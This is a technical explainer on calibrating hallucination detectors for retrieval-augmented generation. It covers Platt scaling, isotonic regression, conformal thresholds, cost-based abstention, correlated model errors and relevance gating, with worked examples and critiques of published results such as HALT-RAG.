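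On a few hundred examples, Platt scaling may also be more accurate than isotonic regression. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) scores each answer by the fraction of its checkable claims that pass verification. On 484 held-out test answers, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.111 for the raw scores, 0.088 after isotonic regression and 0.060 after Platt scaling.

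Neither Platt scaling nor isotonic regression makes a verifier better at telling supported claims from hallucinations. Platt scaling keeps the claims in the same order when *a* is positive, and isotonic regression changes the order only by creating ties. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about medical images, finds the same AUROC before and after Platt scaling, and nearly the same after isotonic regression. The AUROC improved only when the calibration formula included a second score, which measured signs of hallucination. Calibrating a similarity score cannot reduce the false alarms that Sinha found at a 95% detection rate, because any threshold on the new scores corresponds to one on the old.

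### Calibrating on unseen examples

A classifier tends to be overconfident on its training examples. A calibrator fitted to the classifier's scores on those examples would learn the wrong correction, so it needs scores on examples the classifier has not seen. Setting these examples aside leaves fewer for training the classifier.

When labelled examples are scarce, out-of-fold prediction lets the developer use the same ones to train the classifier and fit the calibrator. The developer divides the examples into, say, five parts called folds, trains a classifier on four of them and scores the fifth. After five rounds, each with a different fold left out, every example has a score from a classifier that wasn't trained on it. The developer then uses all of these scores and their labels to fit the calibrator, a curve that maps scores to probabilities.

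However, the calibrator has now been fitted to every label, so measuring its ECE on the same scores makes the error look too low. Isotonic regression is the extreme case, because its ECE on the data used to fit it is exactly zero, however badly it does on new claims. The height of each step in the fitted staircase is the observed share of supported claims on that step, and all claims on a step land in the same ECE bin. A fair test needs labels that were not used for fitting, like the held-out answers in the chemistry study.

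### HALT-RAG

*HALT-RAG* (Goswami and Kurra, 2025) combines these pieces in a detector for RAG answers. It takes the source and the finished answer as input and does no searching itself. It splits both texts into non-overlapping 320-token windows and pairs source windows with answer windows. Two NLI models score each pair, and the system keeps the maximum and the average of their probabilities. It can miss an inconsistency that spans a window boundary.

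HALT-RAG adds to these numbers some lexical features that take little compute: the lengths of the texts, their ratio, and two measures of word overlap. A simple classifier then learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each feature. Goswami and Kurra used logistic regression for summaries and dialogue, and a linear support vector machine for question answering. They calibrated the summary and dialogue classifiers with isotonic regression and the question-answering classifier with Platt scaling. The output is a probability that the answer contains a hallucination.

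Finally, they chose for each task the threshold with the highest F1 among those where at least 70% of the flags are right. The thresholds came out at 0.377 for summaries, 0.395 for question answering and 0.421 for dialogue. The share of flags that are right is called precision. On HaluEval, where about half the answers are hallucinated, the results were:

| | Summaries | Question answering | Dialogue |
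|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 85% | 97% | 78% |
| Precision | 0.712 | 0.984 | 0.706 |
| F1 | 0.776 | 0.979 | 0.739 |
| ECE | 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.013 |
| Precision with about 10% withheld | 0.798 | 0.998 | 0.783 |
| F1 with about 10% withheld | 0.782 | 0.980 | 0.724 |

Flagging every answer would give an F1 of 0.667 on such data, so the summary and dialogue results are much more modest than the one for question answering.

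Goswami and Kurra fitted each calibrator to the out-of-fold predictions and computed all their metrics on those same predictions, so the three calibration errors, though very low, don't estimate how well the probabilities would hold up on new data. This probably matters little for question answering, since a calibrator with two fitted parameters can hardly overfit thousands of answers. The other two errors, 0.011 and 0.013, are harder to interpret. They come from isotonic fits, which should have an ECE of exactly zero on their own data, so some detail of the fitting or the measurement must differ from the textbook version.

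It is also unclear whether the second NLI model, listed as microsoft/deberta-v3-large, had any NLI training. The first, roberta-large-mnli, was trained on an NLI dataset called MNLI, as its name indicates. Microsoft's model card for the second, *DeBERTaV3*, describes a general pretrained model and gives a script for training it on MNLI as a separate step. The card for an earlier model, Microsoft's *DeBERTa*, offers a version already trained on MNLI, with "-mnli" in its name.

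If Goswami and Kurra loaded the second model as named, without that extra step, its outputs were not entailment probabilities. HALT-RAG still reached an F1 of 0.750 on summaries with DeBERTa as its only NLI model, against 0.768 for the full system in the same test. Perhaps they did train DeBERTa first. If they didn't, the classifier must have got most of that result from the lexical features and whatever information an untrained output carries.

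### What withholding verdicts changed

Withholding a verdict on about 10% of answers, which Goswami and Kurra describe as the least confident cases, raised precision on all three tasks. On dialogue, however, F1 fell from 0.739 to 0.724. With precision at 0.783, this implies that the detection rate dropped from 78% to about 67%.

Abstention alone cannot account for the drop. Out of 100 dialogue answers, the standard setting flags about 55 and the stricter setting flags at most 43. That is about 12 fewer flags, but the system withheld fewer than 10 verdicts. At least two answers must therefore have gone from flagged to passed, which suggests that the threshold for flagging also went up. The same arithmetic gives a smaller discrepancy for summaries. Part of the gain in precision came from letting more hallucinations through, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of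 error is, which the next section discusses.

### When hallucinations are rarer

Probabilities calibrated on HaluEval also depend on its even split between hallucinated and faithful answers. With that split, a calibrated score of 0.8 means the odds are 4 to 1 that the answer is hallucinated. If only 10% of answers in actual use are hallucinated, the odds before seeing the score are 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 1. Assuming the distribution of scores within each class stays the same, the odds after seeing the score are 4 to 9, a probability of 0.31.

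HALT-RAG's flags would have the same problem. Its results on summaries imply that it flags 34% of faithful ones. Among 1,000 summaries, 100 of them hallucinated, it would flag about 85 hallucinated summaries and 310 faithful ones, so only about one flag in five would be correct. A developer who knows the new hallucination rate can correct the probabilities by changing b in the Platt formula (here by ln(1/9), or about −2.2). This correction doesn't reduce the number of false alarms at a given detection rate.

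### Guaranteeing a detection rate

The second approach skips probabilities and sets a threshold directly. Sinha's 95% targets came from split conformal prediction, which guarantees a detection rate without assuming anything about how the scores are distributed. "Split" means the examples used to set the threshold are separate from those used to build the detector.

Suppose a developer has n responses known to be hallucinated, scored so that more suspicious responses get higher scores. The developer sorts the scores, takes the k-th lowest as the threshold, and flags any response that scores at or above it. The detector misses a new hallucinated response only if that response scores below the threshold. At most k − 1 of the old scores are then lower than the new one, so the new score is among the k lowest of all n + 1.

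Now assume that the new response is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that all orderings of the n + 1 responses are equally likely. The new response then has the same chance, 1/(n + 1), of taking any place in the ranking. It follows that

P(miss) ≤ k / (n + 1)

The two sides are equal if no scores are tied. To keep the probability of a miss at or below a target α, the developer needs k ≤ α(n + 1), and the best choice is the largest whole number that satisfies this:

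k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋

For Natural Questions, Sinha had n = 595 hallucinated examples and α = 0.05. Since 0.05 × 596 = 29.8, k should be rounded down to 29, and the probability of a miss is then at most 29/596, or 4.87%. The first version of Sinha's paper rounds up to k = 30, which allows a probability of up to 5.03%, slightly over the target. The revised version states the rule for scores where low values suggest hallucination, so rounding up is correct there and gives the same bound of 29/596. With fewer than 19 examples, k is zero for a 5% target, and the only way to keep the guarantee is to flag everything.

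The 5% is an average over the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, so the threshold from any one set can do somewhat better or worse. When Sinha varied the size of the set on Natural Questions, the standard deviation of the detection rate was 1.8 percentage points with 300 examples, 1.0 with 600 and 0.7 with 1,000.

Exchangeability is the assumption most likely to fail in practice. It would fail if the company replaced the model behind its assistant, or if employees began asking about a different subject. In Sinha's datasets, for example, hallucinated responses scored much lower on HaluEval than on Natural Questions. If the scores of hallucinated responses follow a bell curve, the Natural Questions threshold would catch only about 16% of HaluEval's hallucinations.

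The guarantee also doesn't cover false alarms, because the calculation uses no faithful responses. On HaluEval, Sinha's NLI model gave faithful responses an average entailment score of 0.93 and hallucinated ones 0.42, with an AUROC of 0.81. But some hallucinations scored close to 1, so catching 95% of them meant flagging every response that scored below about 0.999, which included virtually all the faithful responses.

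*CiteGuard* uses the same ranking to decide which sentences of a RAG answer to keep. It gives each sentence a p-value, the probability that an unsupported sentence would score at least as well. If a sentence outscores all but 5 of 595 unsupported examples, its p-value is 6/596, or about 0.01. *CiteGuard* then applies a standard statistical correction for testing many sentences at once and abstains on those that do not pass. This aims to limit the share of unsupported sentences among those it keeps, which is closer to what a reader cares about than the share of hallucinations caught.

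### Conflicting results on HaluEval

HALT-RAG's precision and detection rate on question answering imply that it flags only 1.6% of faithful answers. Sinha imitated HALT-RAG with a combination of NLI models that caught 93.2% of HaluEval's hallucinations but also flagged 57% of faithful answers. The choice of threshold does not explain the difference, because HALT-RAG also catches more hallucinations. Chance does not explain it either, since the 95% confidence interval for Sinha's false-alarm rate is 46% to 68%.

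The most likely explanation is answer length. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) found that HaluEval's hallucinated answers average 11.2 words, while its correct ones average 2.3. They trained a logistic regression on six surface features of the answer, such as its word count and number of negations, without showing it the question or the source. It classified 94.4% of answers correctly, with an AUROC of 0.973. Without the length-related features, the AUROC dropped to 0.544.

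HALT-RAG's accuracy on the same task is 97.9%, and its features include text lengths and length ratios. A classifier without access to the evidence achieves most of that accuracy, though using the source may well account for some of the remaining difference. Goswami and Kurra suggest that question answering is easy because the answers are short and self-contained. When they removed the lexical features, F1 fell by only 1.3 points, but they tested this on summaries, so it does not show how much the question-answering result depends on length.

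A detector that has learned this cue would pass "Ten days" and flag "Staff may carry over ten days if they ask by 1 December", whatever the handbook says. HaluBench, another hallucination benchmark, shares the problem because it takes 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval. On those examples, the surface features reach an AUROC of 0.971. *The Illusion of Progress* found that simple measures of answer length rival or beat more sophisticated detectors. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, advises against using HaluEval at all.

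HALT-RAG also differs in that its classifier learns from HaluEval's own labels. Its five folds may separate the two answers to one question, so that the classifier trains on one and is tested on the other. Namjoo and colleagues kept such pairs together and still got their 94.4%. But training does not help much if the features lack the signal. Sinha trained a logistic regression on 200 examples to combine embedding distance, entailment and token overlap, none of which measures length directly. The AUROC rose only from 0.81 to 0.83, and the false-alarm rate at 95% detection remained 100%.

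Sinha's ensemble is also a re-implementation, so its models, features and calibration may differ from the original's. The doubt about HALT-RAG's second NLI model makes it even harder to copy exactly. These differences probably contribute to the gap, but the length cue alone is strong enough to produce most of it. Running HALT-RAG's own code on pairs of answers with equal length would test this directly. Until then, its 0.979 is weak evidence that a calibrated NLI ensemble can tell whether a source supports an answer.

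HaluEval supplies clean, relevant source documents, and Goswami and Kurra also acknowledge that they never tested HALT-RAG on the noisy or irrelevant passages that a real search often returns. If the search for the leave claim returns only the rules for contractors, the entailment score will be low because the search failed. A calibrator fitted only on examples with relevant sources could then assign a high probability of error to the claim, even though the staff handbook supports it.

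## When the verifier should give no verdict

Once a detector has a calibrated probability for a claim, it can pass the claim, flag it or abstain. The best choice depends on how harmful each kind of error is and how harmful it is to leave the claim undecided. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow derived the optimal rule for pattern recognition systems that may decline to classify an input, and the same reasoning applies to claims.

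### Three actions and their costs

Let p be the calibrated probability that a claim is unsupported. Passing an unsupported claim costs m, and flagging a supported one costs f. Abstaining costs a whether or not the claim is supported, for instance because a person then has to check it. Correct verdicts cost nothing, so the expected costs are:

Pass: p × m

Flag: (1 − p) × f

Abstain: a

Passing is cheaper than abstaining when pm < a, which means p < a/m. Flagging is cheaper than abstaining when (1 − p)f < a, which means p > 1 − a/f. The detector should therefore pass the claim if p is below a/m, flag it if p is above 1 − a/f, and otherwise abstain. The middle band exists only if a/m is less than 1 − a/f, or equivalently

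a/m + a/f < 1

If abstaining never has the lowest expected loss, the detector should always give a verdict. It should flag the claim when p is above f/(m + f), where passing and flagging have the same expected loss.

Suppose the penalties are m = 10 for a missed hallucination, f = 2 for a false flag and a = 1 for abstaining. The detector passes a claim if p, the probability that it is hallucinated, is below 0.1, flags it if p is above 0.5, and abstains in between. At p = 0.3, the expected penalty is 3 for passing, 1.4 for flagging and 1 for abstaining, so the detector abstains. Because the penalty for a missed hallucination is five times that for a false flag, passing a claim requires a 90% probability that it is correct, while flagging it requires only a 50% probability that it is hallucinated. If the penalty for abstaining rose to 1.67, the abstention band would shrink to a single cut-off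 at about 0.17.

The rule doesn't need accurate probabilities everywhere. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) considers the case where both errors cost 1 and abstaining costs 0.2, so the boundaries are 0.2 and 0.8. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 then lead to the same decision, but a small error near either boundary can change it. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which no real system has. An alternative is to choose the two cut-offs directly, by finding the pair with the lowest total cost on labelled examples.

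Calibration changes how the detector should act on scores from the verifier of Mulakkayala and colleagues. If the detector took the scores at face value, it would flag every claim with a support score below 0.10, because p would be above 0.9. But only 46% of those claims were unsupported, along with 16% of those scoring from 0.10 to 0.50 and under 10% of the rest. With these shares and the costs above, the detector would abstain on the first two groups, which make up 37% of all the claims, and flag nothing. The decision on the lowest group is close, since flagging costs 1.07 per claim and abstaining costs 1. Few companies know their costs precisely enough to be sure of this decision, since the detector should flag the whole group if a false flag costs 1.8 instead of 2.

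### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage is the share of claims on which the detector gives a verdict, and selective risk is the error rate among those verdicts. A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. To draw it, a developer sorts labelled claims from the most to the least confident verdict, then adds them one at a time and recomputes the error rate at each step. In this invented example, the detector flags claims with p above 0.5, and its confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p.

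| p | Verdict | Outcome | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Pass | Right | 10% | 0% |
| 0.97 | Flag | Right | 20% | 0% |
| 0.04 | Pass | Right | 30% | 0% |
| 0.06 | Pass | Wrong | 40% | 25% |
| 0.90 | Flag | Right | 50% | 20% |
| 0.15 | Pass | Right | 60% | 17% |
| 0.80 | Flag | Right | 70% | 14% |
| 0.25 | Pass | Right | 80% | 12.5% |
| 0.35 | Pass | Wrong | 90% | 22% |
| 0.55 | Flag | Wrong | 100% | 30% |

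Abstaining on the two least confident verdicts cuts the selective risk from 30% to 12.5%. Abstaining on a few more raises the risk again, because the detector withholds correct verdicts but still returns a confident wrong one on the fourth claim. It avoids that error only by abstaining on seven of the ten claims. A superseded handbook that agrees with a false claim could cause this kind of error.

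At that point its verdicts are 100% accurate, but that figure is misleading without the coverage. Comparisons between systems should therefore use the same coverage. Selective risk also gives missed hallucinations and false flags equal weight, and it leaves out the hallucinations on which a detector abstains. When HALT-RAG withheld some verdicts on dialogue, for example, its precision rose but its detection rate fell.

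Because the curve ignores costs, it can also differ from Chow's rule on which claims to leave undecided. With the costs above, the rule flags the claim at 0.55, where the detector's confidence is lowest, and abstains on the claim at 0.15, where its confidence is fairly high.

Even with a good score, abstention has diminishing returns. Suppose a system abstains whenever its chance of error is above a limit t. If the developer lowers t slightly, the system also abstains on cases whose chance of error is about t, so each extra abstention prevents about t errors on average, and fewer as t falls. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes this as Chow's result that the slope of the trade-off between errors and rejections equals the rejection threshold.

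Abstaining may hardly help if the confidence score is poor. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), participants in a graduate course asked GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, difficult multiple-choice science questions, repeating each one 50 times. The confidence score was the share of samples that gave the most common answer. The score was at least 80% in 77% of cases, but the most common answer was wrong in 48% of those cases, compared with 52% overall. Abstaining on the other 23% would have lowered the error rate by only about four percentage points.

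### Guaranteeing an error rate

A developer who can't quantify the harm of errors can limit them instead, and have the system abstain as little as the limit allows. An early example for language models is *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024). A Gemini Pro model answered each question several times without retrieved evidence, then judged how many of its answers agreed. If the agreement score fell below a threshold, the system abstained.

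To set the threshold, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues used a relative of the conformal method from the previous section. They took n questions with known answers and chose the lowest threshold that satisfied

(wrong answers given + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 99 calibration questions and α = 0.05, the system may give at most four wrong answers to those questions. The chance of a wrong answer to a new question is then at most 5%, on average over calibration sets, provided the new question is exchangeable with the calibration questions. On a dataset with long responses, the method abstained less often than baselines that used the model's word probabilities, and it did about as well as those baselines on short trivia answers.

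The 5% limit on errors covers all questions, including those on which the system abstains. A system that answers 20 questions out of 100 and gets five of them wrong meets the limit, although its selective risk, the error rate among the questions it answers, is 25%. A system that always abstains meets any limit, so the method looks for the lowest abstention rate that meets the limit. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues note that agreement between samples cannot reveal an error that the model makes with complete confidence.

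To limit selective risk, Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, measure the error rate among accepted answers at each possible threshold and compute an upper confidence bound on it. They then choose the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping the bound below the target.

One such bound is the Clopper-Pearson bound. If a system made k errors in n accepted answers, the 95% upper bound is the highest true error rate at which k or fewer errors would have at least a 5% chance of occurring. With no errors, the bound u solves (1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives 5.8% for 50 answers. With three errors in 50 answers, the observed error rate is 6%, but the bound is 14.8%.

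Trying many thresholds also makes it more likely that one of them will look safe by chance. A union bound corrects for this by dividing the 5% among the thresholds. With ten thresholds, each gets 0.5%, and the upper bound on the error rate after 50 answers without an error rises from 5.8% to 10.1%.

A more recent result shows that some targets require heavy abstention whatever method the developer uses. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026), μ is the error rate without abstention and α is the target for selective risk. If μ is above α, the system must abstain on at least

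(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of all cases. This is the ideal in which it abstains only on cases it would get wrong. In the ten-claim example, μ is 0.3, so a target of 0.1 requires abstaining on at least 22% of claims. In practice that means three, because one error among eight verdicts is still 12.5%. On one set of search questions, the five open-weight models that Kotte averaged were wrong 80% of the time, so a 10% target would require abstaining on at least 78% of the questions.

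Real scores do worse than this ideal. Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, and at strict targets the best of three bounds could certify only 80 of them. The guarantees also depend on the data staying the same. The system missed the target in 14 of 16 cases where a threshold set on one dataset was used on another whose error rate exceeded the target.

### Quotations from the Qur'an and Hadith

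Religious quotation is a useful test of abstention because the source texts exist and the wording matters. *IslamicEval 2025* (Mubarak, Malhas and colleagues, 2025) was a competition built on answers from six language models told to cite the Qur'an and Hadith, the reports of the Prophet Muhammad's sayings and deeds. Experts in Islamic studies marked each quotation as correct or incorrect. The Arabic-focused model ALLaM got 84% of the Qur'an verses it quoted right, compared with under 5% for Llama 3.1 8B.

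In Subtask 1C of the competition, systems had to replace each misquotation with the exact original or report that no original existed. The best team got 68.18% right, while declaring every misquotation uncorrectable would have scored 67.52%.

Every system had to answer for every quotation, so Rushdi, Khan and Akengin (2026), in *When the Model Shouldn't Cite*, added a way to abstain that requires no retraining. They combined published outputs with runs of their own, including models from different families, to get seven outputs for each quoted span of text. They scored each span by how much the outputs disagreed with the majority answer, and the system abstained when the score was above a threshold. They calibrated the threshold on 60% of the data, using a Clopper-Pearson bound with a union-bound correction.

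On the competition's development data, the system exceeded the leaderboard's reference score when it abstained on 14% of the spans. When it abstained on 44%, it was right on 94% of the rest, and this was the region where the bound could certify its error rate. Out of 100 spans, that is about 53 right answers, three wrong ones and 44 left for someone else to check.

The comparison with the leaderboard is loose because the other systems answered everything and were scored on a test set whose labels are not public. Rushdi and colleagues therefore use those scores as reference points and don't claim a direct win. The development data is also small, with 50 annotated answers, though an answer can contain several quotations. Because so many misquotations have no original, part of the 94% may come from models agreeing that nothing can be corrected. Accuracy on the quotations that have an original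 would be more informative.

### Agreement is weaker than a text match

Seven matching outputs would be strong evidence if the models made their errors independently. They don't, as *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found by giving nine models 1,000 entailment problems, the same kind of task that a verifier performs. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

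k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The nine models had an average correlation of 0.391, so they were worth 2.18 independent votes. Seven models with the same correlation would be worth 2.09. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. On 51 problems, all nine were wrong. Human annotators disagreed a lot on a third of the problems, so agreement among the models may be more reliable on easier material, but Kohli attributes only a small part of the shortfall to shared difficulty.

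Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge the same claims. If the two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 10% of false claims, both will accept the same false claim 1% of the time when their errors are uncorrelated, and just over 3% of the time when the correlation is 0.25, the average the study found for model outputs. In the experiments, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false. The researchers also read verdicts from the models' internal activations. With this method, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in pairs from the same family and 8.9% in pairs from different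 families.

Voting on answers has the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

*Visual Sanad* (Abtahi, Shahid and Maksud, 2026) shows how agreement among models could fail on quotations. The models saw images of English Qur'an verses with references and had to decide whether each reference was right, without looking anything up. A strong model can do this from memory: GPT-5.5 accepted none of the 1,800 wrong references and made almost no errors on the right ones. But eight open-weight models accepted between 52% and 99% of the wrong references. Five of them accepted at least 92%, so a panel of those five would agree on most of the wrong references. The models could abstain, but none did so on more than 0.62%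 of the images. Abtahi and colleagues recommend retrieving the verse from a canonical source, or abstaining if that is impossible.

A text match compares the quotation with the source, so it doesn't depend on the models' memory. The Qur'an is short enough for a program to compare a quotation with every verse and show the reader the closest one, so the reader can see where any words differ.

Matching can still fail when the quotation is badly distorted or the collection is large and varied. The top team in Subtask 1C combined exact matching, alignment and a reranker, but had trouble with rare Hadiths. In the easier task of judging whether a quotation was correct, the best team retrieved candidate passages by approximate matching and had a language model compare the wording. It got 89.8% right, while calling every quotation correct would have got 70%. Disagreement among models is therefore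 most useful when no authoritative text is available or when choosing which quotations a person should check first.

### Three reasons to abstain

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for withholding a verdict. One is ambiguity, where the right label is unclear, and the other is novelty, where the input is unlike the training data. A verifier that depends on a search has three reasons: the search may find nothing relevant, relevant passages that do not settle the claim, or passages that contradict each other.

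In the leave example, an NLI model might give these invented scores to the claim that staff may carry over ten days:

| What the search finds | Highest support | Highest contradiction | What the detector should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No passage about leave | None | None | Search more widely |
| A rule that requests must be in writing | 0.03 | 0.03 | Ask a person |
| Two current policies, one with ten days and one with five | 0.96 | 0.96 | Report the disagreement |

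Suppose the detector reduces each row to one number, support divided by the sum of support and contradiction. The second and third rows both give 0.5. The ratio is undefined for the first row, and a developer who needs a default would probably choose 0.5 there too. Calibration can't separate the rows afterwards, because claims with the same score get the same probability. The detector abstains in all three cases, so the employee can't tell whether the handbook lacks a rule or contains two that conflict.

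*ERA* (2026) similarly objects that a single confidence score in a RAG system cannot distinguish a lack of knowledge from conflicting evidence. It represents the model's own knowledge and the retrieved text as separate amounts of evidence, then measures how much they conflict. A simpler start for a detector is to keep the support and contradiction scores separate and record whether the search returned anything relevant.

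Many systems still combine the reasons for giving no verdict. The fact-checking agent in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) can return "confirmed", "refuted" or "uncertain", and it uses "uncertain" whenever the evidence is not decisive. "Not enough information" can also come from a safety rule that overrode the judge, as with the Labor Day claim that Pavlíček and colleagues describe. In that case the developer should look at the rule, and the user doesn't need more evidence or an expert.

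The penalty for abstaining also depends on the reason for it. If a wider search is automatic and usually settles the claim, the penalty might be 0.2, instead of 1 for asking a person. With m = 10 and f = 2, the range of probabilities for abstaining then widens to 0.02–0.9. The detector should search again before giving most verdicts, but ask a person only about claims with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.5.

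If the passages are relevant but don't settle the claim, searching again may just return the same ones. A person can look for the missing limit or ask the department that set it. But the detector first has to recognise that the evidence is insufficient, and learning to recognise an empty search doesn't teach it to do that. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) trained a verifier on examples where a placeholder stood in for missing evidence. The verifier recognised new placeholders perfectly, but it never answered "not enough information" for any of 54 scientific claims paired with related but insufficient passages.

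*Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering* (2026) trained models to abstain when retrieval had missed the answer, but it leaves open how to teach them to judge partly relevant evidence. Language-model judges can also mistake a missing fact for a contradiction. The prompt in *LLMpedia* (2026) therefore reserves "refuted" for evidence that positively contradicts a claim, and it includes three worked examples.

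Conflicts are hard to recognise from confidence alone, because adding a contradictory passage can make a model more confident. In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) gave six open-weight models 920 yes-or-no health questions, each with one document that supported the right answer and one that contradicted it. When the correct document was added before the wrong one, four of the six models became more confident than they had been with the wrong document alone. Average accuracy was 82.5% with the correct document first and 71.4% with it second, and reversing the order changed 11% to 25% of answers, depending on the model.

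Han and colleagues then trained a detector to predict which answers would be confidently wrong and combined its output with the model's confidence. When the wrong document came first, this raised accuracy on the answered questions over confidence alone, by an average of 3.6 points at 75% coverage and 14.4 points at 25%. But they trained a separate detector for each arrangement of documents, and in practice there is no label showing which passage is wrong. A detector trained on other arrangements was worse than confidence alone at ranking errors, with an AUROC of 0.58 against 0.66. A system that finds two incompatible leave policies would do better to show the employee both, with dates and sources, than to guess which one applies.

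## What it means when no similar passage is found

Suppose a search for evidence that staff may carry over ten days of leave returns nothing about leave. The answering model may have invented the rule. The corpus may lack the document that contains it, for instance because the company publishes its leave policy on a separate website. Or the passage may be in the corpus but the search missed it, perhaps because the passage uses the words "unused holiday entitlement".

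Each cause needs a different response. If the rule was invented, the detector should flag it. If a document is missing, more searching won't help, and someone has to add it. If the search missed a passage, a reworded query may find it.

When a search finds no similar passage on a familiar topic such as employee leave, an invented claim is often the least likely cause. If the model invents a ten-day limit and the handbook sets five, a working search finds the five-day rule, and the verifier can label the claim contradicted. An invented claim leads to an empty search mainly when its whole subject is made up, such as a court case that never took place.

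A verifier that must choose between "supported" and "unsupported" has to call the claim unsupported in all three cases. The label "not enough information" is more accurate, but it doesn't separate the causes either. Some verifiers produce a normal-looking score even without evidence. Mulakkayala and colleagues' formula, which compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", gives a number whether or not the prompt contains a passage. Without a passage, the number can only reflect what the model learned in training or its tendency to give one answer over the other.

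### One score for two situations

*HalluScan* includes a detection method that retrieves five passages for each claim and combines relevance and entailment in one number:

Evidence score = max over passages of (probability that the passage entails the claim × relevance of the passage to the claim)

The hallucination score of an answer is 1 minus the average evidence score of its claims. Two invented search results for the leave claim show what the multiplication hides:

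| Best passage found | Relevance | Entailment | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule that leave requests must be in writing | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| A notice about the canteen | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.045 |

In the first row, the search found a passage on the right topic, but the passage does not support the claim. In the second, it found almost no evidence, and the entailment score of 0.75 is spurious. NLI models do produce such scores. *HalluScan* attributes the weak results of its plain NLI method to high entailment scores for fluent text, even when the text is false. Multiplying by relevance lowers these spurious scores, but the combined scores don't distinguish the two rows.

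Multiplying relevance by entailment also lowers the score of good evidence that is worded differently from the claim. A reworded ten-day rule with a relevance of 0.50 and an entailment of 0.96 scores 0.48, the same as a passage with a relevance of 0.96 and only a 50% chance of entailing the claim.

This method did worst of the six in the benchmark, with an AUROC of 0.454 on 600 answers. The benchmark had reversed the method's scores because they seemed to point the wrong way. Without the reversal, the AUROC would be 0.546, so the method was close to guessing either way. Its hallucination score was about 0.94 for nearly every answer, right or wrong, so the average evidence score was only about 0.06. This could mean that the searches found nothing useful or that the NLI model rejected relevant passages. The answers came from four small models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, and the method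 may do better on answers from larger ones.

### A separate gate for relevance

A relevance gate separates the two situations. The detector first discards every passage whose relevance falls below a threshold. If no passage is left, it records that the search found nothing and doesn't run the verifier. Otherwise, the verifier judges the remaining passages on entailment and contradiction alone.

With a threshold of 0.4, the rule about written requests passes the gate, and its entailment score of 0.05 shows that it does not support the claim. The canteen notice fails, so its accidental entailment score of 0.75 is ignored. The reworded rule passes and keeps its score of 0.96. The gate does not show why a search found nothing, and a passage that passes may still not settle the question. The next section discusses that case.

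To set the threshold, a developer needs claims whose supporting passages are known. For half of the claims, the developer removes those passages from the corpus, so that the search has no supporting passage to find. With a threshold of 0.4, the right passage might pass for 97 of 100 claims whose passages remain, and an irrelevant passage might pass for 30 of 100 claims whose passages were removed. At 0.6, the figures might be 80 and 5.

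The stricter gate detects more of the empty searches, but it also makes 17 other searches empty. The looser gate is often the better choice, because the verifier can still reject an irrelevant passage but can't recover one that the gate discarded. A cosine of 0.4 may be low for one encoder and high for another, so the developer has to retest the threshold after changing encoders.

### A threshold sweep

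*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests several similarity thresholds in a system that checks deep research agents, AI systems that plan a series of web searches and write a report from the results. The system cuts documents into chunks of 15 sentences and discards those whose similarity to the claim is below the threshold. A reranker then picks the best five, and the claim needs support from only one of them. A small NLI model accepts a claim at once if it is more than 99% confident of entailment, and a language model judges the rest.

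With everything else fixed, accuracy on FEVER changed as follows:

| Similarity threshold | Accuracy | Points below the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 94.3% | 0.9 |
| 0.4 | 95.2% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 91.9% | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 86.4% | 8.8 |
| 0.7 | 80.3% | 14.9 |

Setting the threshold 0.1 too low does much less harm than setting it 0.1 too high, as expected if later steps can correct the errors caused by a low threshold but not those caused by a high one.

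The 95.2% accuracy is probably optimistic. Zhan and colleagues measured it on FEVER, the same benchmark they used to justify the threshold, and their NLI model's name indicates that it was trained on FEVER too. On SciFact-Open, a set of scientific claims, accuracy was 87.3%. Zhan and colleagues also merged FEVER's Refuted and NotEnoughInfo labels into "unsupported" because they consider the distinction subjective. The sweep therefore shows how well the gate preserves supporting passages, but not whether it separates an empty search from a contradiction.

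The prompt's rule for ambiguous cases is that the judge should answer "supported". Zhan and colleagues note that this rule makes their estimates of how often research agents hallucinate conservative. A detector with the same rule would let doubtful claims through. It would also treat two kinds of uncertainty in opposite ways, since it would count a claim with no passage as unsupported and a claim with an unclear passage as supported, without abstaining in either case.

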